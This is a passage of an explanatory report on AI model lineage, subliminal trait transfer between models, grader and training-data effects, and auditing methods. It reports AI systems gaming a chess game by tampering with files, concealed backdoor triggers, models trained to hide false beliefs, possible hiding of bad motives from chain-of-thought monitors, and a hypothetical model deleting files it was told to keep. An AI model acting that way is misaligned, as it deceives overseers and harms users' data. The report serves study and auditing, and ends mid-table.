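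Anthropic has said much the same about the later pairs. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) calls those two "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the company describing Fable and Mythos as "the same underlying model" at the November launch. These statements connect Fable with Mythos within each version, but they don't connect one version with the next. Versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 could be one base with three rounds of post-training, or Anthropic could have trained a new base in between.

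Anthropic says that Mythos 5's post-training followed "the pretraining process", but doesn't say whether that process began from random weights. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

### Training cutoffs and stock phrases

Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page, gives these dates:

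| Trained on data up to | Models |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 |
| August 2025 | Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 |
| January 2026 | Opus 4.7 |

Opus 4.6 may be Opus 4.5 with new post-training, and Opus 4.7 may have a new base, but the cutoff dates are weak evidence for either claim. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 have the same cutoff, though they are probably different networks, since Haiku is Anthropic's small, fast model and Sonnet is larger. The cutoffs may just show when Anthropic last refreshed its data. Anthropic could also have added the five months of newer text in Opus 4.7 by continuing to pretrain an old base.

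Knowledge cutoffs are also easy to confuse with the dates when data collection ended. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives Fable 5.2 a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. Opus 5 came out more than three months before Fable 5.2, but the EU form gives July 2026 as the end of its data collection. Because these are different kinds of date, they don't show that Fable 5.2 has the older base.

Anthropic's standard descriptions are even less informative. On its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its models, Anthropic (2026) says that Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 each "was pretrained on large, diverse datasets to acquire language capabilities". It used the same words for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in 2025. This would be true whether a model had its own pretraining run or inherited another model's base. Anthropic's general account of Claude, which divides training into pretraining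 and post-training, is no more specific.

Anthropic also draws some safety conclusions about Sonnet 5.5 from tests of Opus 5.5. Sonnet 5.5 is weaker on most of the company's tests, so Anthropic concludes that it can't have crossed a danger threshold that Opus 5.5 didn't reach. This argument is based on capability and would work just as well for two unrelated models, so it isn't evidence of common ancestry.

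The word "predecessor" can be similarly misleading. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) uses it for Sonnet 4.6, the product that Sonnet 5 replaced. In the same post, Anthropic describes Sonnet 5's performance as close to Opus 4.8's. Sonnet 5 could have started from Sonnet 4.6's weights, or it could be a new network distilled from an Opus model.

Stanford CRFM asked Anthropic about Claude 4 for its Foundation Model Transparency Index. According to its *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company scored on only three of the first 36 indicators, all three about how it acquires data. Anthropic got zero for synthetic data sources, training compute and basic properties such as model size, and usually replied that the information was proprietary. It also got zero for describing the stages of training. It had mentioned pretraining and several post-training techniques, but Stanford found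 no clear, complete list of stages and couldn't tell whether the company's older papers still applied.

Stanford gives developers a sample answer for each indicator. In the one for synthetic data, an imaginary developer says it used its previous model and an early checkpoint of its current flagship. A similar answer from Anthropic would have shown which older models shaped Claude 4 through the text they generated, without revealing how Anthropic built them.

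### Grok 4, as told in a livestream

Elon Musk and several xAI researchers presented Grok 4 in a livestream on 9 July 2025 (Axios, *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*, 2025). Viewers reported that the opening slide showed the same amount of pretraining for Grok 3 and Grok 4, but much more reinforcement learning for Grok 4. R&D World quotes xAI researcher Tony Wu as saying that the company put "a lot of compute into reasoning and RL" between the two models.

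The most natural interpretation is that xAI kept Grok 3's base and post-trained it much longer. But equal pretraining compute doesn't prove the weights are the same, because xAI could have used the same amount on a second run. Wu described where the company used its compute and didn't mention a starting checkpoint.

*Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* seems to suggest otherwise. It reports that Grok 4 took over ten times as much processing power to train as its predecessor. If that figure covers all of the training and both models used the same amount of compute for pretraining, Grok 4's reinforcement learning must have used more than nine times as much compute as its pretraining. The tenfold increase more likely applied only to reinforcement learning, which would fit the slide.

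xAI launched Grok 4 without publishing a model card, and Willison (2025), in *Grok 4*, couldn't find benchmark results that the company had published in writing. xAI probably doesn't owe an EU summary until August 2027, because it released Grok 4 more than three weeks before the duty began.

xAI still gave its audience a better clue to Grok 4's base than Anthropic gives about Opus 5's on a legal form. The form would nevertheless be a better place for the information. Viewers have to interpret a slide for themselves, and a company at a launch wants to impress them, whereas a filing is dated, easier to check later and open to a fine if it is false.

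### From Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.8

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* says Grok 4.5 was built on V9, a foundation model with 1.5 trillion weights, and improved with coding data from Cursor. The article on Grok 4's "questionable behavior" lists Grok 4 at 1.7 trillion. If both figures are right, Grok 4.5 isn't just Grok 4 with more post-training, but neither figure comes from a technical report. The Cursor data may also have given Grok 4.5 some of other models' habits, since coding sessions can contain code written by whichever model the customer used.

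xAI has filed an EU summary for Grok 4.5, which AIAL grades C for both transparency and usefulness. Under the form's wording, xAI wouldn't have to name V9 unless it had put V9 itself on the EU market. AIAL lists no summary for Grok 4.7, found or missing. If Grok 4.7 also uses V9, xAI could argue that the two belong to one lifecycle, but the missing entry alone is no reason to think so.

The AI Accountability Lab also noted that the section on illegal content in xAI's Grok summary doesn't mention removing child sexual abuse material. xAI may well have removed it without saying so. If a later Grok inherited weights from an earlier model, filtering only the new training data wouldn't undo what the earlier model had already learned.

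Musk gave an unusually detailed update on Grok 4.8 on 10 November. The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite* quotes him as saying that pretraining was finished and reinforcement learning was under way. He also said xAI had rewritten "from scratch" its software for reinforcement learning and for running the model, but this refers to the software, not the weights. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that Musk expected a limited release that week and gave no date for a general one.

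A separate pretraining stage suggests a new base, although xAI could have started that stage from V9 or another old checkpoint. If Grok 4.8 does have a new base, xAI's version numbers are as misleading as those of the imaginary Heron models, because the base changed with a step of only 0.1 but probably kept its weights from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

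## How behaviour passes from one model to the next

If xAI did pretrain Grok 4.8 from scratch, the model should not have faults that existed only in its predecessors' weights, but synthetic data and graders could still pass on other faults. Experiments on small open models are the best evidence about inheritance through weights, while two incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are more informative about synthetic data and graders.

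### Owls and random numbers

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that one model can acquire another's preferences from data unrelated to those preferences. They called this subliminal learning. In their best-known example, they instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then trained a second copy of the model only on the numbers the first had generated, and the copy became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

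The experiment has since been repeated on open models by van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They followed these steps:

1. Give the teacher a standing instruction such as "You love owls. You think about owls all the time."
2. Have it continue 30,000 number sequences, discard any answer that isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
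3. Fine-tune a student on them. The student starts from the same weights as the teacher but never sees the instruction.
4. Fine-tune a control student on numbers from the same model without the instruction.
5. Ask both students neutral questions, such as what their favourite animal is.

The researchers needed the control because training on any numbers could change how a model talks about animals. They also trained a simple classifier to tell the teacher's numbers from the control numbers. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing, so a developer inspecting the data would have found little.

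They confirmed the effect in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, where it was larger for politicians than for animals. The control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, compared with about 78% for the student whose teacher had been told to love him. But Qwen became less likely to name dogs, elephants and tigers after training on numbers from teachers told to love them, and Mistral's Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait.

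Subliminal learning can pass on skills and triggered behaviours as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters and then had it answer 11,000 unrelated questions. Training a student on those answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. They also trained a teacher model to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on number sequences from that teacher replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names.

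In a third experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game by tampering with the game's files. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for the control students. Some of these results depended on giving the student the teacher's token probabilities as well as its chosen tokens, and every student showed the behaviour less strongly than its teacher. Even so, the results show that a rule with a hidden trigger can pass from teacher to student through data that contains neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

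### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why shared starting weights help. Zhang and Chen (2026) restate its core for a single small training step in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*. The shared starting weights are θ₀, and training on the trait moves the teacher's weights to θ₀ + Δ. J is a table of how much each output on the number task changes when each weight changes slightly.

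1. The trait training changes the teacher's outputs on the number task by about JΔ.
2. The student is still at θ₀, so JΔ is also the gap between its outputs and the teacher's.
3. One small training step to close that gap changes the student's weights in proportion to JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped.
4. Multiplying the student's change by the teacher's, weight by weight, and adding up the results shows whether they point the same way:

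Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. The student's first step therefore goes partly in the teacher's direction, unless the trait didn't change the number outputs. In that case JΔ is zero and the student doesn't move. If the teacher also learned the trait in one small step, Δ is the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, so a student moving partly that way acquires some of the trait.

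Suppose a model has only two weights, and trait training raises the first by 3 and the second by 1. The number output is the first weight plus twice the second, so it rises by 5. The student's step is proportional to 5 × (1, 2), or (5, 10). Like the trait training, this step raises both weights, and the dot product of the two changes is 3 × 5 + 1 × 10 = 25, or 5². But the student changes the second weight more, while the teacher changed the first more, so the student learns the trait imperfectly.

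If the two models have different starting points, the gap in step 2 includes every other difference between them, and the student has its own J, so the square in step 4 no longer appears. The theorem then doesn't guarantee transfer or rule it out.

Real training takes many steps, and the guarantee covers only the first. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested what happens after that step in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones with no meaning. The teacher learned to read digits. The student started from the same weights and learned only to copy the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

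The student's update also pointed towards better digit recognition at 78% of the training steps, though the agreement was tiny, averaging 0.0075 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. When Kitkana and Arora removed only the part of each update that pointed that way, the student copied the spare outputs as well as before, but its digit accuracy fell to 10%. A proposed defence that holds the student's outputs near their original values early in training reduced accuracy only to 49%.

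A student that starts from the same weights as its teacher doesn't always pick up the teacher's behaviour. In one of Zhang and Chen's experiments, the teacher learned to confuse trousers with sandals, and the student copied only the teacher's answers about digits. A narrow, simple network passed on about 41% of the confusion. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, passed on almost none, because learning the confusion hardly affected their answers about digits. Zhang and Chen also found that transfer weakens when the teacher's weights move very far from the shared starting point.

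### How much a shared base matters

Dubiński and colleagues recount that the owl preference didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues did report transfer between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which fits the theorem if OpenAI built both from the same weights. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) also found in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that transfer in the digit-recognition setting strictly requires shared starting weights.

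The requirement is less strict for language models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used two families of small research models, Pythia and OLMo, whose developers had trained many versions with different random starting weights and different data. The table gives the share of students that were more likely to name the teacher's animal than any control student was, followed by the median gain among those students in percentage points. "Different pretraining" means the same text in another order for Pythia, and other text for OLMo.

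| Teacher and student | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained base | 97%, 35.3 points | 86%, 9.6 points |
| Same random start, different pretraining | 47%, 6.0 points | 37%, 2.1 points |
| Different random start, same pretraining | 16%, 1.9 points | 48%, 3.4 points |
| Both different | 19%, 0.8 points | 37%, 2.5 points |

Tang and colleagues found more transfer than chance would explain in every row. Transfer was by far the strongest when teacher and student had the same trained base. Sharing only the random starting values increased transfer much less, and in OLMo it had no effect.

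These results make the GPT-4o experiment somewhat weaker evidence of shared weights. One unrelated Pythia pair produced a gain of 61 points, so a single striking result could come from models with different bases. Strong transfer for several traits and in both directions would be more convincing.

The model that wrote most of the worked examples for DeepSeek's R1 had the same base as R1, which closely matches the conditions that favour passing on traits. R1 could therefore have acquired traits from that model that nobody would find by reading the examples.

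Whether this happens in full-scale training is less certain, because most experiments train only a small add-on to the weights, called a LoRA adapter. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was strongest for adapters of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports that training all the weights produced no transfer in three models.

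Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute that conclusion. They tuned the learning rate separately for each adapter size and found that transfer was strongest with the smallest adapters. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that favoured cats, a student with the smallest adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But transfer grew with the number of different examples, and a student with all its weights trained needed orders of magnitude more of them. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer in a small Pythia model with all its weights trained.

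The effect isn't confined to adapters, though adapters make it much easier to produce. Commercial developers have far more training data than these researchers used, but they also mix it with other data, which could weaken the signal. Feng and colleagues tried penalties that keep the student close to its original weights, but these penalties made the transfer stronger.

Rewriting the data may reduce the transfer, but not reliably. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the signal depends on arbitrary connections inside a particular network, which would explain why shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed it in earlier experiments. In Pythia, however, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones that matched them only in how often each number appeared, and 40–92% of the transfer remained.

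### When the student sees the teacher's probabilities

Shared weights matter less when a student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Tang and colleagues tested this with on-policy distillation, a method also used for DeepSeek-V4 and Muse Glimmer. The students trained on ordinary text they had written themselves. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including some pairs from different families. In the smaller Pythia models, pairs with the same base had no consistent advantage.

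The text never mentioned bears, but the teacher still gave "bear" a higher probability than usual as the next word. When the researchers removed animal names from the probabilities, almost none of the preference passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one. Some of it still passed between copies of the same model.

A developer could therefore clean every sentence of a training set and still pass on a preference through the probabilities the teacher gave to words that don't appear in the text. Some developers store only the teacher's most likely tokens to save space, as Meta did for Glimmer's pretraining, but this doesn't prevent transfer by itself. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, transfer was strongest with only 5 to 30 tokens at each step.

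Ordinary prose can also carry a preference between unrelated models. Feng and colleagues describe other researchers' experiments in which a teacher model with a favourite country or religion answered everyday questions, and the researchers removed any answers that mentioned the favourite. Models from other families still picked up the preference. Later investigation found slight traces of the preference in the text, and people and AI judges could often detect them. This looks more like ordinary learning from a biased author than the owl experiment.

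### Whether later training removes a trait

Later training may remove a trait that a model inherits with its weights, but it doesn't always. In 2024, a group led by Anthropic researchers trained models to misbehave only when a certain cue appeared in the prompt, and standard safety training often failed to remove the hidden behaviour. This shows that a deliberately planted trait can survive, but not that accidental ones usually do. Good traits can also last. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the benefit of favourable text early in training remained after the models went through identical post-training.

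Van der Weijden and colleagues' experiment is a small, more recent example of how later training affects an existing habit. Qwen originally refused 20–25% of questions about its favourite politician. It refused about as often after training on 10,000 ordinary number sequences, but less often after training on 10,000 sequences from teachers that had a strong preference for a particular politician. Since the amount of training was the same, the difference came from the source of the numbers.

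A trait can also seem to disappear when a test fails to trigger it. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with Qwen's usual system prompt in place. In one version, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt and 12.9% without it, not far above the original model's 8.9%. Feng and colleagues found students that answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal but put the teacher's animal in their stories. A developer who asked only the direct question would have concluded that the training had no effect.

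Behaviour can still pass from an old version of a model to a new one after continued pretraining. Tang and colleagues took checkpoints from one Pythia model's pretraining, gave one a preference and trained others on numbers it generated. A teacher built on the checkpoint at 85,000 steps passed more of its preference to later checkpoints than to a student built on the same checkpoint. Pretraining ended at 143,000 steps, 68% more than the teacher's checkpoint had received. By comparison, DeepSeek added only about 12% to V3's pretraining tokens to make V3.2.

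That experiment measures whether two versions can still pass traits to each other, not how quickly an existing trait fades. Zhu and colleagues could match parts of Llama 3.2 3B to its parent after trillions of tokens of retraining, but matching weights don't show that a trait has persisted, because a network can keep much of its structure and still behave differently. To measure persistence directly, a developer would have to test for the same trait before and after continued pretraining, using prompts that reliably elicit it.

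### The goblins in GPT-5

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a verbal habit that spread through several GPT-5 releases without needing shared weights. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors. OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed at first, but the increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

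The company traced much of it to "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so goblins came up about 78 times as often in the average Nerdy response as in the average response without it.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI had used a reward signal to encourage Nerdy's playful style. When OpenAI compared answers to the same problems, it found that this signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. This preference was unintended, and the model learned to use these words as an easy way to sound playful.

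The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins also increased without them, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI suggests that the habit then spread through reused data. Rewarded answers mentioned goblins more often, some of the model's answers became worked examples for later training, and those examples increased the mentions further.

GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI found many examples containing the words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also found too many raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (The frogs were mostly legitimate.)

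GPT-5.5 probably has a newly pretrained base, so the habit appears to have passed from one base to another through the training data. The grader may also have contributed, because GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI had found the cause. OpenAI doesn't describe training the same model with and without the suspect examples, a test that would have separated the two explanations.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, and mentions of goblins became less common in GPT-5.4. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words from its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to its programming tool, Codex, to suppress that model's mentions of goblins. The instruction suppresses the habit but doesn't remove it from the weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets users switch the instruction off.

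A grader that scores overconfident answers slightly higher could start the same cycle, which would be harder to detect than the spread of goblin mentions because there would be no unusual word to search for.

### A training error in three Claude models

Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally because of its capabilities, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that Anthropic disclosed in its alignment risk update for the model. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

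Anthropic had accidentally exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function, the grader in reinforcement learning. The same technical error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The AI safety organization Redwood Research adds that an earlier error had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains of thought, mostly near the end of training. It also describes a case involving Opus 4, which it attributes to a miscommunication.

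Developers read a model's reasoning partly to find out whether it is planning something it shouldn't. If the reward function has access to the reasoning, training may favour reasoning that scores well. The model could then learn to leave out a bad motive while still acting on it, and the people monitoring it would lose a useful warning. The exposure doesn't prove that this happened to any of these models. Its effect would depend on what the reward function scored and whether the reasoning changed the score.

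A fault in the training software reaches every model that a developer trains with it, whether the developer starts from an old checkpoint or from random values. The three models therefore didn't need common weights to be affected in the same way, and an accurate family tree of Claude's weights wouldn't show the fault.

Fixing the software protects only training done after the fix. If the fault affected a model's reasoning, a later Claude model could still inherit that effect through the earlier model's weights or worked examples.

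### What a fresh pretraining run would remove

The experiments and incidents suggest that a developer who starts again from random weights should expect different results for different kinds of trait.

| Where the trait comes from | Expected result of new pretraining |
|---|---|
| Old pretraining text that the developer leaves out this time | Mostly removed |
| Old pretraining text that the developer uses again | Likely to return |
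| A hidden preference or trigger that exists only in the old weights | Mostly removed, with some risk from distillation |
| A habit visible in old models' worked examples | Stays until the developer filters or replaces the examples |
| A preference of the grader | Stays until the developer changes the grader |
| A fault in the training software | Stays until the developer fixes it |

The third row is the least certain. Number sequences and similar data usually transfer little behaviour between models with different bases, so new weights should block most of this transfer. But a commercial developer may train a new model on millions of an old model's answers, and the small effects in Tang and colleagues' experiments could add up over that much text. If the developer also trains the new model to match the old one's token probabilities, a different base offers much less protection.

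New pretraining can remove good traits too. If favourable text about AI made the old model safer, the new model won't have that benefit unless the developer includes similar text. The developer would also have to repeat any fix made only in the old model's post-training.

Any protection from hidden signals in the old model's text is strongest for the first product built on the new base. When that product writes worked examples to train a second product on the same base, teacher and student again share base weights, which is when subliminal learning happens most easily.

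## What auditors can do with and without a known lineage

An auditor can look for an inherited trait by testing the new model alone or by comparing it with an older one. Comparison can reveal changes that ordinary tests miss, but the auditor needs to know which model is the ancestor and be able to run it. A model's lineage also affects which old safety results a developer can sensibly reuse, which models should grade it, and which products to retest after someone finds a fault.

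### Comparing a model with its ancestor

As a network reads text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Model diffing compares two related models, often through their activations, to find out what the training between them changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, describe a method that doesn't need the training data:

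1. Run the ancestor and the descendant on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the ancestor's activations from the descendant's for each of the first five tokens.
3. Average the differences over all the texts, which leaves the shift that is there whatever the text is about.
4. Insert that average into a simple prompt and see which words the model produces.
5. Add a multiple of the average to the descendant's activations while it answers unrelated questions, which exaggerates whatever the training added.

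For a model trained on false facts about baking, step 4 produced words such as "Culinary", and step 5 made the model write about cake when given an unrelated request.

The researchers tried this on 33 models with known peculiarities. They gave the results to an AI agent, which could also send five prompts to both models. The agent identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. One of the 33 was a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, and the agent identified this preference without sending any prompts. Model diffing can therefore detect at least some traits that pass through innocent-looking data.

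An auditor may not need the model's immediate parent. For five sets of false facts, the method worked about as well when the researchers compared the altered model with its original base instead of with the chat model in between.

The 91% is probably far too optimistic for a commercial model. When Minder and colleagues mixed the special training data with an equal amount of ordinary text, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the general topic. Commercial post-training is more like ordinary chat training than like training on 40,000 documents about cake, and ordinary chat training left few or no readable traces.

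*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) had more success with mixed data by comparing the models' outputs. The method uses logits, the scores a model gives every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. At each position in a large sample of text, the method lists the tokens whose scores rose most from ancestor to descendant, then counts which tokens appear most often across the lists. Both models must use the same tokenizer.

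Kocher and colleagues tested their method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models rate highly, and then to hide them. A single pass found words related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for instance, matched a belief that reward models give higher ratings to recipes containing chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. Some human teams had failed at a similar task after tens of hours. But Kocher and colleagues matched the words against a list of the 52 beliefs, and an auditor who saw only "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "aluminum" would still have to guess what they meant. The results also depend on the choice of text. Words for colours, which related to a belief about Spanish answers, turned up when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

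Auditors may also be able to reuse their tools within a lineage. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examines a tool that learns to describe one model's activations in plain language. It applies the tool to fine-tuned versions of that model and calls this a promising approach to diffing.

All these methods look for differences between the descendant and its ancestor, so they can miss a fault that the descendant inherited unchanged. To find such a fault, the auditor has to compare the descendant with an earlier ancestor that lacks it, or test the ancestor's behaviour directly.

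### Comparing releases and searching checkpoints

A simpler comparison is to give successive releases the same prompts. Google DeepMind reports five such measures for Gemini 3.1 Pro against Gemini 3 Pro: text safety, multilingual safety, image safety, the tone of refusals, and unjustified refusals. None changed by more than 0.33 percentage points. Google also reviewed the flagged answers by hand and found that the regressions were overwhelmingly either false alarms or not egregious.

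A small change in the average failure rate can hide larger changes on individual prompts. If the old release fails on 100 of 10,000 prompts and the new one fails on a different 100, the average is the same, but the new release has 100 new failures. An auditor should therefore compare the answers prompt by prompt. This works for any two models, but it is more informative if one is known to descend from the other, because the new failures then point to the training in between.

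If the developer kept its checkpoints, it can trace a fault to the interval between two of them. It tests the middle checkpoint, discards the half that can't contain the change, and repeats, which takes about ten tests for 1,000 checkpoints. The developer can then examine the training data and grader used in that interval.

This shortcut assumes that the fault stays once it appears. If it comes and goes, the developer has to test many more checkpoints. A fault can also be present in a base model but undetectable until post-training gives the model a way to act on it, so the problem may have begun before the first checkpoint that fails a test. To find such faults, the developer can give several early checkpoints the same short round of assistant training before testing them, though that training could introduce new faults.

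Outsiders can search Olmo 3's public checkpoints this way, but for DeepSeek's R1 they can only compare the finished model with V3-Base.

### When a developer can reuse old safety results

In the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, Google DeepMind refers readers to the 3 Pro card for known limitations, acceptable uses, safety policies, and risks and mitigations. For the most severe risks, it ran a full new evaluation covering weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment instead of reusing the older model's results.

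The new evaluation showed that the model's cyber capabilities had increased and that its score on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, had risen from 1.04 to 1.27, where 1 is the human reference level. The model also succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, that no earlier model had solved consistently. It stayed below Google's critical levels, but a developer that reused the parent's results would have missed these changes in a model released only three months later.

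Google tests models at fixed intervals and whenever it detects a significant jump in capability, regardless of their ancestry. It sets an alert threshold below each critical level, and if a model stays under the threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular test won't reach the critical level. This "safety buffer" is reasonable for capabilities that grow fairly steadily, but it offers less protection against new tendencies, such as deleting files without permission, because these can appear without any jump in capability.

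The EU's voluntary code has a rule for sharing results between models. Under Appendix 2 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a company can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk. The reference must have been through a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code came out, and the company must know enough about it. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

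- The company foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks relevant to the risk, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise it.
- The company knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

A model doesn't need to share weights with its reference model to qualify, and sharing them isn't enough, since Gemini 3.1 Pro would probably fail the second condition for cyber risk with 3 Pro as its reference. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together and shows that Opus is safe. The smaller models could then qualify if they have similar safeguards, whether or not they have any of Opus's weights.

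A company that uses the rule doesn't have to arrange independent external evaluations of the new model for that risk. This saves work but removes a chance to catch a shared mistake. If the tests of the reference missed a fault in its base, its close relatives are the models most likely to have the same fault, and quick capability benchmarks are unlikely to reveal it. If the reference later loses its safe status, the company has six months to find another reference or complete the assessments it skipped.

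The code also requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market, and lighter tests at points the company chooses, such as after a certain amount of time or training. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* doesn't require companies to repeat parts of "the model's previous" assessments that still apply. Given that wording, it seems to matter somewhat whether a successor counts as the same model. The company can reuse results that still apply if it does, but may otherwise need to meet the three conditions above.

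### Models that grade their relatives

If an AI judge makes the same mistakes as the model it is grading, it will approve wrong answers that a more independent judge would have caught.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs of models did so 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random guessing. As one would expect, the rate was higher for Llama 3.2 90B Vision and its parent, Llama 3.1 70B, which did so 97% of the time.

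In a larger set of 349 models, coming from the same company was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement, and having the same architecture with about 8. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 agreed on 99.9% of their shared errors, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models. Choosing a judge from another company is therefore sensible but doesn't guarantee independence.

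Judges can also be biased towards answers from related models. Measuring this bias requires controlling for answer quality, because a Qwen judge might favour Qwen answers only because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared the support a family's answers got from a judge in the same family with the support the same answers got from other judges. In 9,312 comparisons, the same-family judge gave them 6.7 percentage points more support on average.

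| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Familiarity may be part of the explanation, since the judges predicted text from their own family more easily, but the order of the answers was a bigger problem. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the judges picked a different winner 55% of the time.

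*Play Favorites* (2025) found bias towards a judge's own model family in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found some evidence of bias between generations, with the image-reading model LLaVA-1.5-13B tending to favour its successors.

A judge model may favour student models trained on text from its relatives, and the bias depends on how close the relation is. *Preference Leakage* (2025) scored this bias at 23.6% when the text came from the judge itself, 19.3% when it came from a model derived from the judge, 8.9% when it came from another model in the same series, and 2.8% when it came from a different series in the same family. A company name is therefore a poor substitute for a known lineage, because it groups the 19.3% cases with the 2.8% ones.

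Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The standard formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation. Ten judges at 0.21 are worth 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5. If they were close relatives with a correlation of 0.8, they would be worth about 1.2. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' shared mistakes. An auditor can do that without knowing the lineage, though the examples may not include the mistake that matters.

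### A fault in release B

Suppose a company sells seven models, A to G, and an auditor discovers that B, when asked to tidy a folder, occasionally deletes files the user told it to keep. If the company discloses the models' lineage, the auditor can plan the retests as follows.

| Release | Connection with B | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Same unreleased base, separate post-training | Test the base if possible; retest A |
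| C | Built from the finished B | Retest first |
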